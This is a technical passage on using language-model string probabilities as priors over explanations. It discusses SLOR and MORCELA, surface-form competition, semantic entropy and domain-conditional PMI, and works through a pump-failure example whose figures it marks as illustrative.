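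Lau and colleagues argue that acceptability can't simply be probability. They cite a sentence about the deadly firepower of hunters that occurs once among the nearly 5 million sentences of the British National Corpus. Raters gave it an average acceptability of 3.69 out of 4, but nobody would expect it to appear in a new corpus of the same size, so its probability must be much lower than one in 5 million. We also can't call every sentence above some probability threshold grammatical, because a language has no limit on its number of grammatical sentences, and only a finite number can pass any threshold. For example, at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more, since all the probabilities add up to 1.

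But there is some connection, because people mostly say acceptable things. Lau and colleagues therefore looked for a formula that would remove the influences on probability that don't affect acceptability, mainly length and word frequency. One of the best was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein had introduced in 2012 for another task:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log P_u(s)] / |s|

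P(s) is the probability of the string and |s| is its length. P_u(s) is its unigram probability, the product of the overall frequencies of its words, regardless of order or context. If one word in 20 in a large corpus is "the", each "the" in the string contributes a factor of 0.05. Subtracting log P_u(s) from log P(s) adjusts for rare words, and dividing by |s| gives an average per word or token.

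The table applies SLOR to the two wordings of the fuse explanation, and all its numbers are illustrative. The assumed overall frequencies are 0.05 each for "the" and the full stop, 1 in 100,000 for "fuse", 1 in 50,000 for "blew" and 1 in a million for "ruptured".

| Wording | log P(s) | log P_u(s) | Difference | SLOR (4 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fuse blew | −8.1 | −28.3 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
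| the fuse ruptured | −12.7 | −31.3 | 18.6 | 4.7 |

The raw scores differ by 4.6 nats. Of this, 3.0 nats come from "blew" being 20 times as frequent as "ruptured" in general, and the subtraction removes them. The remaining 1.6 nats come from people usually saying that fuses blow, which a correction for single words can't remove. Dividing by four then reduces the gap to 0.4, but only because the unit is now nats per token, which has the drawbacks of length normalization.

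To test such formulas, Lau and colleagues machine-translated sentences from the corpus into another language and back, which introduced errors of varying severity. They collected ratings for 2,500 of these sentences and trained several kinds of language model on about 100 million words. For their recurrent neural network, the correlation between raw log-probability and the average rating was 0.32. Dividing by length raised it to 0.39. Subtracting the unigram log-probability without dividing gave 0.31, no better than the raw score, but doing both gave 0.53. For comparison, one person's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average of everyone else's.

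### Fitting the corrections to the model

SLOR makes the same allowance for word frequency and length whatever the model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested whether this suits more recent models. They replaced SLOR's fixed corrections with two adjustable numbers, β and γ, and called the result MORCELA:

MORCELA(s) = [log P(s) − β log P_u(s) + γ] / |s|

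With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is SLOR. A smaller β makes less allowance for rare words. With β = 0.6, for example, the allowance for "ruptured" over "blew" would be 1.8 nats instead of 3.0. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones, because it is also divided by the length.

Tjuatja and colleagues used human ratings of 1,450 sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each model, they fitted β and γ on four fifths of the sentences at a time and measured the correlation on the rest. They tested base models from two families, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and OPT (up to 30 billion). MORCELA correlated more closely with human ratings than SLOR did for every model. The largest gains came with the two biggest Pythia models, where MORCELA's correlation was up to 0.33 higher than that of raw log-probability and 0.17 higher than SLOR's. The gain over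 SLOR closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between two random halves of the human raters.

The fitted β was below 1 for every model and γ was always positive, so SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. The positive γ is consistent with the effect of padding on an average, since plain division by length scores long sentences too high. γ mattered more than β. Fitting β alone brought little or no improvement, while fitting γ alone was nearly enough for the smallest models.

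Larger models needed less correction for frequency, though every model still needed a substantial one. Tjuatja and colleagues suspected that larger models are better at predicting rare words in contexts where those words are likely, such as the name of a chemical compound in an article about it. On about 100 million tokens of held-out text, they compared each token's probability in context with its overall frequency and found that larger models generally predicted rare tokens better. A large model should therefore penalize "ruptured" less than a small one does if the context shows that an electrician is writing.

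Other results also suggest that no single formula works for every model. The 2019 work that counted misspellings found SLOR performed poorly with the models it tested. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) calls SLOR the most robust of the early scores but reports that PenLP, a length-adjusted score, worked better for later models.

SLOR also depends on where the word frequencies come from. Tjuatja and colleagues could count tokens in Pythia's training data, which is public. OPT's training data is not public, so they estimated the frequencies from 100,000 texts generated by the largest OPT model they tested. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), which uses SLOR as a control variable, took its frequencies from English Wikipedia. "Impeller" will be much more frequent in engineering manuals than in any of these sources, so the choice of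 source can change a string's SLOR even when the model stays the same.

### Message and grammar in one number

Hu and colleagues extend their sum over messages to include mistakes. In their model, a writer has a message m and either follows the grammar, which produces exactly one string, or makes an error, which produces a similar but ungrammatical one. With g equal to 1 for a correct sentence and 0 for a faulty one, the probability of a string is

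P(s) = Σ P(s|m, g) × P(g|m) × P(m),

where the sum covers all messages and both values of g. Suppose that errors have a small probability ε, which is roughly the same for every message. Nearly all the probability of a grammatical string then comes from writers who meant its message and made no error, so P(s) is about (1 − ε) × P(m), and log P(s) is close to log P(m). An ungrammatical string that is one error away has a log-probability of about log P(m) + log ε plus a constant. If one writer in a thousand makes that particular error, it costs 6.9 nats.

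Grammar therefore has almost no effect on the ranking of explanations that are all grammatical. Their ranking depends almost entirely on P(m), which in this scheme includes the choice of phrasing and so equals the mention probability times the wording probability.

They derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B for Chinese. Most of the sentence pairs were minimal pairs, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence differ as little as possible.

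If the two sentences in a pair convey the same message, their log-probabilities should be positively correlated across pairs. Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in both languages. The correlation generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning. They estimated this difference with a separate model that represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers.

The model also predicts that the gap in log-probability within a pair will correlate with the gap in human acceptability ratings, since the message cancels and only the error is left. They did correlate in both English and Chinese. The correlation should again be weaker for pairs that are less alike in meaning. It was in English, but there was no clear sign of this in the Chinese data.

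Finally, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when minimal pairs are broken up and pooled, because the sentences then differ in their messages. Hu and colleagues measured separation as the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. They tried five scores, including raw log-probability, average log-probability per token and SLOR. The average and SLOR did best, but no score exceeded 0.75. Within minimal pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80% of the time.

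Some linguists draw a more sceptical conclusion from results like these. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compared 50 ordinary sentences with four kinds of variant: grammatical but less frequent, ungrammatical, odd in the situation, and odd in meaning. It found that probability was an unreliable guide to what the language allows. Hu and colleagues would reply that their theory predicts this whenever messages differ, and that a model may still have learned the grammar. The two sides disagree about what the models know, but both accept that a single string probability combines several influences and that none of them can be measured without holding the others fixed.

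### From grammaticality to plausibility

Controlled comparison also applies here. If two strings differ in only one respect, the difference in their log-probabilities is informative about that respect. Minimal-pair tests of plausibility rely on the same idea. The argument against thresholds applies too. No log-probability cut-off can separate plausible explanations from implausible ones, because only finitely many strings can lie above it, and a plausible explanation can always be reworded to fall below it.

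Researchers studying grammar hold the message fixed while they vary the form, but for a prior over explanations, the message is what matters and the form is a nuisance. Holding the form fixed while varying the message is much harder, because a different claim nearly always needs different words. For example, "the fuse failed" and "the motor failed" differ by only one word, yet "fuse" and "motor" differ in overall frequency.

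The grammar studies also provide no evidence that probability tracks plausibility. Hu and colleagues use log P(m) for the plausibility of the message when they derive their second prediction, but that term cancels when they compare the two members of a pair. The test would therefore have come out the same if log P(m) had nothing to do with plausibility. Tjuatja and colleagues used only pairs of sentences that earlier researchers had judged equally plausible, so we can't learn anything about plausibility from their fitted corrections.

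SLOR's correction for word frequency can make a prior worse. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" should get about the same score for acceptability, but the first is far more probable as a report of what somebody saw in a London street. "Cat" is the more frequent word partly because people see more cats, so correcting for word frequency removes this information as well as differences that only reflect word choice.

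The same thing can happen with the pump. Suppose the model gives "the impeller jammed" a probability of 0.00002, one fifteenth of the probability it gives "the fuse blew". The impeller is the rotating part that moves the water. If "impeller" makes up one word in 10 million of general text and "jammed" one in 500,000, the string's unigram log-probability is −35.2 and its SLOR is 6.1, compared with 5.1 for "the fuse blew". SLOR reverses the ranking because "impeller" is rare outside texts about pumps.

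Hu and colleagues' derivation helps explain this result. They show that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the text before it, which measures how much more probable the word is after that text than in general. Any word related to pumps scores high, whether or not the part it names often fails.

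## Surface-form competition among strings with the same meaning

SLOR adjusts for the frequency of single words, but a hypothesis can also get a low string probability because writers have many ways of stating it. The probability that they state it at all is divided among those wordings, so a prior based on one string includes only one wording's share.

This happens because different strings are mutually exclusive outcomes, even though the hypotheses they express can often be true together. All possible completions of "The pump stopped because" share a total probability of 1. But "the fuse blew" and "the fuse has blown" are true in the same circumstances, "the fuse blew" and "the motor seized" can both be true, and "the fuse blew" implies "an electrical part failed". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this is unusual in machine learning. In image classification,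 an image in one class is not also in another, whereas a sentence usually means the same as many other sentences.

### The best string and the best meaning

Suppose hypothesis A has a single wording with a probability of 0.04, and hypothesis B has ten wordings with a probability of 0.01 each. A's wording is four times as probable as any wording of B. But B's wordings have a total probability of 0.10, so B is the more probable meaning by a factor of 2.5. Comparing single strings instead of meanings therefore shifts the odds towards A by a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats.

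Holtzman and colleagues named this effect surface-form competition. In the formula P(s|c) = P(m|c) × P(s|m, c), it comes from the wording probability P(s|m, c), which is 1 for A and 0.1 for each wording of B. This factor lowers the log probability of a hypothesis string by −ln P(s|m, c) nats.

The number of paraphrases matters less than how evenly writers use them. If B had one dominant wording with a probability of 0.091 and nine rare ones with 0.001 each, the total would still be 0.10, but the dominant wording would lose only 0.09 nats and score well above A. The loss also depends on which wording the researcher writes down, since any of the nine rare ones would lose 4.6 nats.

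Longer explanations can usually be worded in more ways. If an explanation has ten places where either of two synonyms is equally likely, it has 1,024 wordings, and the log probability of each is 6.9 nats lower than that of the meaning as a whole. Part of the penalty for length is therefore surface-form competition, so correcting for length and surface-form competition separately may correct for the same effect twice.

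### The whirlpool bath and the closed bar

Holtzman and colleagues introduce the problem with a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which aren't among the options. "Whirlpool bath" can then get a lower probability than "puddle", even though the strings that describe some kind of bath have a high combined probability.

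Even trivial differences, such as capital letters, divide the probability among strings with the same meaning. When GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America, it gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the option is written "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability. This division does no harm when a model writes its own answer, because any correct wording will do. It causes errors when one wording has to represent the whole concept, as a hypothesis string does in a prior.

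In the bath example, though, "whirlpool bath" and "bathtub" are both correct but differ in meaning, because a whirlpool bath is a special kind of bath. If the question were which of the two the man used, they would be rival hypotheses, and a good prior would favour the ordinary bathtub.

The same is true of another of their examples, in which the text to complete is "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the first about 55 times as probable. Both scored below "it was crowded", which is a worse explanation because bars usually close at a fixed time. Holtzman and colleagues then used what they call scoring by premise, in which they reversed the sentences and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was 3:30 AM so". Both log-probabilities were about −12, higher than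 for the version with the crowd.

The two times, 3 AM and 3:30 AM, explain equally well why a bar closed, but they aren't paraphrases, because they can't both be when it closed. More bars may well close on the hour than on the half hour, so part of the 4-nat gap could be information that a prior should keep. Scoring by premise discards that information along with the competition. It uses the probability of the premise given the hypothesis, which corresponds to the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This avoids competition between hypothesis strings because it doesn't measure how probable the hypothesis itself is, so a Bayesian method would still need a prior from another source.

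### COPA Flipped

Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) test to check whether competition explains the errors of plain string probability. Each COPA question gives a statement and two possible causes or effects of it. Normally the statement comes first, and the model scores each option as a continuation. In COPA Flipped, each option comes first, "because" becomes "so" (or vice versa), and the model scores the original statement. The scored string is then the same for both options, so neither option can lose probability to its own paraphrases.

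The table shows the accuracy of plain string probability on both versions. The four smaller models belong to the GPT-2 family and the four larger ones to GPT-3.

| Parameters | COPA (%) | COPA Flipped (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.0 | 63.2 | +2.2 |
| 350 million | 67.0 | 66.4 | −0.6 |
| 760 million | 69.8 | 70.8 | +1.0 |
| 1.6 billion | 69.0 | 73.0 | +4.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
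| 6.7 billion | 75.8 | 76.8 | +1.0 |
| 13 billion | 79.2 | 79.0 | −0.2 |
| 175 billion | 85.2 | 83.6 | −1.6 |

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface-form competition is the main reason plain scoring does worse than their method, domain-conditional PMI. The figures support this only weakly. Flipping helped at four model sizes, made no difference at one and hurt at three, with an average gain of 0.7 points. It hurt at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, where domain-conditional PMI reached 89.2% on the original test, so removing the competition closed none of the gap between the two methods there.

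Flipping also removes the effects of length and word frequency, because both options are now judged by the same continuation, so a gain in accuracy would not have shown that competition was to blame. The loss at the largest size doesn't show that competition is harmless either, because flipping may make the sentences less natural. "So" and "because" aren't perfect inverses, as Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge, and awkward sentences may have lowered the models' accuracy and hidden a real gain.

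### A bound on the competition

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, objected that better accuracy can have several causes and set out to measure the competition itself. For a question x and a list of answers ℓ, they define it as

SFC = Σ [P(G_ℓ|x) − P(ℓ|x)],

where the sum covers the listed answers and G_ℓ is the meaning class of ℓ, the set of all strings that express the same answer. Each term is the probability that an answer's unlisted paraphrases take away from it. If a list contains the wording of A from the earlier example and one of B's ten wordings, A contributes 0 and B contributes 0.09.

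Calculating this requires a list of every string in every meaning class, which researchers almost never have. But they can easily compute the total probability of the listed strings, which Wiegreffe and colleagues call the probability mass on answer choices. The probability of the unlisted paraphrases is part of the remainder, so the competition can't exceed 1 minus that mass. For A and B, the mass is 0.05 and the bound is 0.95, more than ten times the true value.

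The bound is more useful when the listed answers have most of the probability. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all those strings meant "puddle", the total for that meaning would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still rank first. In general, competition can't change which answer ranks first if the unlisted probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. With only two listed answers, this holds exactly when the top one has a probability above one half.

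Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the test to three base models (OPT 30B and two versions of GPT-3, curie and davinci) and three models trained further on instructions or tasks. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA (elementary science) and MMLU (57 subjects). The first prompt format contained only the question, and the second added a list of the answers. The third gave each answer a letter, and the researchers scored only the letter. The table compares the first and third formats on MMLU, with one worked example in the prompt.

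| Model | Mass, question only (%) | Mass, letters (%) | Accuracy, question only (%) | Accuracy, letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5 | 97.9 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6 | 98.5 | 34.2 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4 | 98.7 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4 | 97.6 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4 | 99.4 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 65.3 |

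Showing the answers moved nearly all the probability onto them for every model, but two of the three base models became less accurate, falling almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Putting more probability on the listed answers therefore doesn't guarantee better choices. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the letter format requires the model to match a letter to an answer earlier in the prompt, which weak base models may fail to do.

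Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured the effects of the question and the answer list separately on MMLU, without worked examples in the prompt. Adding the question raised the total probability of the listed answers by only about 3 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by about 12 points. The question thus mostly changed how the models divided probability among the listed answers. It did little to reduce competition from other wordings, because nothing in it favored the listed wording of an answer over any other.

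### From listed answers to free-form explanations

Methods that use string probability as a prior usually resemble the question-only format, because the model sees the context but no list of explanations. In that format, Wiegreffe and colleagues could rule out an effect of competition for at most 19.6% of questions, whatever the model, dataset and number of worked examples, and for at most 7.3% with the base models. With lettered answers and at least two worked examples, they could rule out an effect for more than 95% of questions with each of the other three models.

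The bound gives almost no information about a free-form explanation. In the pump example, "the fuse blew" and "the motor seized" have string probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, so the competition could be anything up to 0.9996. Most of that probability belongs to other explanations and to continuations that explain nothing, but the bound counts all of it as possible paraphrases. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that competition has changed the ranking. Passing it would require a string with a probability of around one half, which a sentence-length explanation rarely has.

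Passing the test guarantees only the ranking, but Bayes' rule also requires the odds. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the odds are 1.6 to one in favour of the whirlpool bath. They would be 1.2 to one if all the unlisted probability belonged to paraphrases of "puddle", and 1.9 to one if it all belonged to paraphrases of "whirlpool bath". This difference doesn't affect the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it can affect the result of an update. Evidence that favours the puddle by 1.5 to one would make it the more probable hypothesis if the odds were 1.2 to one, but not if they were 1.6 or 1.9 to one.

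Free-form methods have an advantage over multiple-choice tests because hypotheses sampled from a model tend to have common wordings, whereas a test's author can choose an odd one such as "U.S. of A." This helps most with short answers. When an explanation has thousands of about equally common wordings, each has a tiny share of the probability, even the ones the model samples.

Researchers who compare string probabilities still take precautions against surface-form competition. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) relies on careful prompt design, including consistent formatting and attention to leading spaces. These precautions can keep "Paris" from competing with "PARIS", but they can't prevent competition between paraphrases such as "the fuse blew" and "a blown fuse cut the power".

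### Summing over the meaning class

The direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings in a meaning class. Because the wording shares within a class add up to 1, they drop out, and only the mention probability remains:

P(m|c) = Σ P(s|c), summed over all strings s that express m.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the probability of the meaning Paris is 0.9. They use such sums to calculate semantic entropy, the average negative log-probability of the meanings, which measures how uncertain a model's answer is. In this example, the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.94 when the three strings are counted separately.

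Nobody can list every member of a class, so the method uses a sample. A model generates several answers to the same question, and a program sorts them by meaning. It puts two answers in the same class if each entails the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other in the context of the question. The context is needed because an answer like "Paris" isn't a claim on its own. A smaller model trained to recognise entailment makes these judgements. The program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class, because an answer equivalent to one member is equivalent to them all.

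Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested how well semantic entropy, which is computed after grouping answers by meaning, predicts wrong answers. They sampled ten answers per question and averaged the results over 30 combinations of models and tasks. A random wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a random right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping. Grouping therefore removes variation that has little to do with correctness. As they note, the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, because all ten answers then agree. Summing the probabilities of a hypothesis's wordings measures how often the model would state it, which can be high for a popular mistake.

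There are two ways to estimate a class's probability from a sample, and they can give very different results for long explanations. One is to take the share of sampled answers that fall into the class. The other is to add up the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings in the class. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a common version of the second method, which first divides each string's probability by the total for the sample.

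Suppose two hypotheses each have a mention probability of 0.5, but one has a single wording and the other has a million equally common ones. In 1,000 samples, each hypothesis will turn up about 500 times, so counting samples correctly estimates 0.5 for each. Adding the probabilities of the distinct strings in the sample gives 0.5 for the first hypothesis but only about 0.00025 for the second, because the sample contains only about 500 of its million wordings. After normalization, the first hypothesis gets 0.9995. Summing over a sample therefore leaves almost all of the surface-form competition that the sum was meant to remove.

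This can easily happen with sentence-length text. In Eikema and Aziz's translation experiments, all 1,000 samples were often different. Adding string probabilities works for short answers such as "Paris", where a few strings hold most of the probability. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) pools the answers from several models and several versions of a question, scores the whole pool, and adds up the probabilities in each class without dividing by the total or by length. Each sum is a lower bound on the class's probability, because wordings outside the pool can only add to it.

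Length-normalized scores aren't probabilities, so summing them wouldn't give the probability of a class, and the total could exceed 1. Kuhn and colleagues still use length normalization in some of their tests, where it may help to predict errors.

Counting, however, needs many samples for rare hypotheses. In the pump example, a blown fuse has a mention probability of 0.006 and a seized motor 0.004. Ten samples would miss the fuse 94% of the time, giving it an estimated prior of zero. Even 1,000 samples would contain only about six mentions of the fuse and four of the motor, so chance would often put them in the wrong order.

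Missing meanings also distort semantic entropy. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey, reports that the usual approximations underestimate it and that estimating the number of possible meanings corrects this. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) develops such an estimator for small samples. For a prior, the estimate would indicate how many hypotheses are missing but not which ones. The survey also describes a method that steers a model towards answers with different meanings. Steering finds rare hypotheses sooner, but it also changes how often each hypothesis appears, so the counts no longer estimate mention probabilities.

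### Errors in sorting strings by meaning

The accuracy of a sum depends on how well the program groups strings by meaning. If the program splits one meaning into two classes, strings in one class still compete with those in the other. If it merges two meanings, each total includes the probability of the other's strings. In the example with A and B, splitting B's ten wordings into five pairs would give each pair 0.02, and A would again rank first with 0.04.

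Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 answers they had sorted by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, obtained much worse results with pairs chosen to be difficult. When one correct answer was much longer than the other, as when "It is Paris" was compared with a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital, entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29. The two findings are compatible because most sampled answers to a simple question are similar in length. Explanations vary more, so the harder test is probably more relevant to a prior over explanations.

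The main alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) sorts answers this way, without an entailment model. Embeddings tend to make the opposite mistake, grouping answers that differ in meaning. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, a general-purpose embedding model still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, because nearly all the words were the same. "The fuse in the pump blew" and "the seal in the pump blew" could therefore end up in the same class. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* found that one embedding method agreed with a human rater on about four fifths of answer pairs.

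Hoche and colleagues therefore trained a comparison model for the task, which reads each answer together with the question. They used sampled answers that another model had marked as right or wrong, and trained the comparison model to place two right answers close together and a right and a wrong one far apart. It improved results in 120 of the 126 combinations of method, model and dataset that they tested. The best version separated right from wrong answers with an average score of 0.76, against 0.68 for the best existing method, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

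This training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Why did the pump stop?", where "the fuse blew" and "damp got into the switch" could both be correct. A model trained this way on explanations would learn to merge different hypotheses whenever both were true.

Some strings have more than one meaning, and there is no clean way to divide their probability among those meanings. "The fuse failed" may mean that it blew or that it had corroded. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong partly to several classes, so a prior could assign most of this string's probability to the blown fuse and the rest to corrosion. Choosing the fractions well would require knowing what writers usually mean by the phrase.

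### General and specific claims

Sorting answers into separate classes can't properly handle an example from Farquhar and colleagues. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The entailment test put these answers in different classes because the date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the date. The answers are different hypotheses, but both can be true, so separating them made the model appear uncertain even though its answers agreed.

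The more general of two such claims must be at least as probable as the other, but its string often scores lower because writers who know the details usually give them. Summing over paraphrases doesn't correct this, because "the fuse blew" isn't a paraphrase of "an electrical part failed". Suppose writers complete "The pump stopped because" as follows, with each row summed over all wordings.

| What the writer states | Mention probability | Implies an electrical fault? |
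|---|---|---|
| The fuse blew | 0.30 | Yes |
| A relay burned out | 0.10 | Yes |
| An electrical part failed | 0.05 | Yes |
| The motor seized | 0.20 | Leaves it open |
| There was no electrical fault | 0.01 | Implies the opposite |
| Anything else | 0.34 | Leaves it open |

"An electrical part failed" has a mention probability of 0.05, one sixth that of "the fuse blew", even though the second implies the first. One could correct the order by adding to each claim's probability the probabilities of all the statements that imply it. "An electrical part failed" then scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45, and a more general claim can never score lower than a more specific one. Entailment models already judge separately whether one statement implies another and whether the reverse holds, so they could be used to compute this sum.

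The repaired number is the probability that a writer's explanation implies an electrical fault, which is still different from the probability that there was one. A writer who blames the motor hasn't denied that a fuse also blew. Statisticians call such a sum a belief function. It never gives a general claim a lower value than a specific claim that implies it, but its values for a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1. Here those values are 0.45 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.54 is the probability of explanations that don't settle whether there was an electrical fault.

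Prefix probability, which leaves out the stop symbol, can't rise as tokens are added. Wiegreffe and colleagues use this fact to prove their bound. "The fuse blew" therefore always scores at least as high as "the fuse blew and the motor seized", which is correct. But the same fact leads to an error with "or". "The fuse blew or the motor seized" is true whenever the fuse blew, so it must be at least as probable as "the fuse blew", yet its prefix probability can't be higher because it begins with the same words.

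Even with the stop symbol added, the "or" sentence in the pump example can't be more probable than the short one. After "the fuse blew", the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.5, so all the longer sentences that begin this way share the other 0.5. The "or" sentence could match the short one only if it had all of that remaining probability, which would leave none for "the fuse blew when water got in" or any other continuation.

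### A claim and its negation

Exactly one of "the fuse blew" and "the fuse did not blow" is true of a given fuse at a given time, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Their string probabilities add up to almost 0, because nearly all the probability goes to strings about other things. If the first string has a probability of 0.0003 and the second 0.0000003, the total is about 0.0003. Summing over paraphrases would raise both numbers but wouldn't make them add up to 1, since most writers who explain why a pump stopped don't mention the fuse.

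Dividing the probabilities of "The fuse blew" and its denial by their total makes things worse. "The fuse blew" would get 0.999, only because people rarely explain a stoppage by something that didn't happen. The same calculation would make a seized motor nearly certain, as well as any other cause that people offer more readily than its denial. Ten mutually exclusive explanations could each get 0.999, even though their probabilities should sum to at most 1.

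A yes-or-no question avoids part of this problem, because "yes" and "no" are both natural answers and have few paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When the models saw only a generic prompt instead of the question, the 2.7- and 13-billion-parameter versions scored 62.2% and the 6.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions scored 37.8%. These two scores add up to 100%, as one would expect if two of the models always preferred one word and the other two always preferred the other. With the passage and question included, the largest model scored 62.5%, hardly better than always giving the more common answer.

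They also tested entailment, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Using plain string probability, the largest GPT-3 model was right 56.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for always choosing the more common label. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so neither result is a good guide to what later models can do. Both tests also score a single label, such as "yes" or "no", after the model has read the claim. A model could answer every question correctly and still give "an electrical part failed" a lower string probability than "the fuse blew", because the ranking of the two strings depends on what people choose to write.

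Ordinary multiple-choice tests rarely contain answers that would reveal such violations. Wiegreffe and colleagues checked how often one listed answer was the beginning of another, the simplest sign that two answers might be logically related. They found at most 24 cases in 1,140 MMLU questions, 5 in 500 from CommonsenseQA and none in 500 from OpenbookQA. A model can therefore score well on these tests even if its string probabilities break the rules for general claims and negations.

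## Dividing by a baseline probability

Estimating the probability of a whole meaning class takes many samples. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for surface-form competition that takes less computation. It divides a string's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt. "Whirlpool bath" is an unusual phrase in both places, so the division cancels much of the effect of wording, but it also cancels the prior.

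### Computing domain-conditional PMI

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more probable a string s becomes given a context c. It is log [P(s|c) / P(s)]. A positive value means the context makes the string more probable, and zero means it makes no difference.

The difficulty lies in P(s), the probability of the string with nothing before it. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of this number varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no training in scoring excerpts on their own and many test answers are extremely rare on the web. They therefore measured the baseline after a "domain premise", a few words that indicate what kind of text should follow. It is usually the end of the question prompt, such as "because" for COPA or "the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA. If b is this baseline prompt, domain-conditional PMI is

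PMI_DC(s, c) = log P(s|c) − log P(s|b).

In the pump example, c is "The pump stopped because" and b is "because". We add up the log-probabilities of the string's tokens when it follows c, do the same when it follows b, and subtract the second total from the first. The baselines in this table are made up, like the other pump figures.

| Hypothesis string | Log-probability after "The pump stopped because" | Log-probability after "because" | PMI (nats) |
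|---|---|---|---|
| the fuse blew | −8.1 | −13.8 | 5.7 |
| the motor seized | −9.2 | −15.4 | 6.2 |
| the fuse in the pump's electrical circuit blew | −21.9 | −29.9 | 8.0 |

The motor now ranks above the short fuse wording, because people give blown fuses as the reason for more kinds of things than they do seized motors. The long fuse wording has moved from last place to first. Its raw score was 13.8 nats below the short wording's, but its PMI is 2.3 nats above. "Pump's" is unlikely after "because" alone but likely after a mention of the pump, so the long wording gains PMI by repeating a word from the prompt. Domain-conditional PMI can therefore still depend on wording, though in a different way from the raw score.

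### Results with GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 used a similar score, with "Answer:" or "A:" as the baseline prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that it improved validation results on only 5 of the 17 datasets in that comparison. Holtzman and colleagues chose a baseline prompt for each test and had more success. With the largest GPT-3 model and no worked examples in the prompt, domain-conditional PMI was best or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets. The table gives its percentage accuracy on six of those sets. "Baseline alone" means choosing the answer with the highest probability after the baseline prompt, without the question.

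| Test | Chance | Baseline alone | Raw | Averaged by length | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

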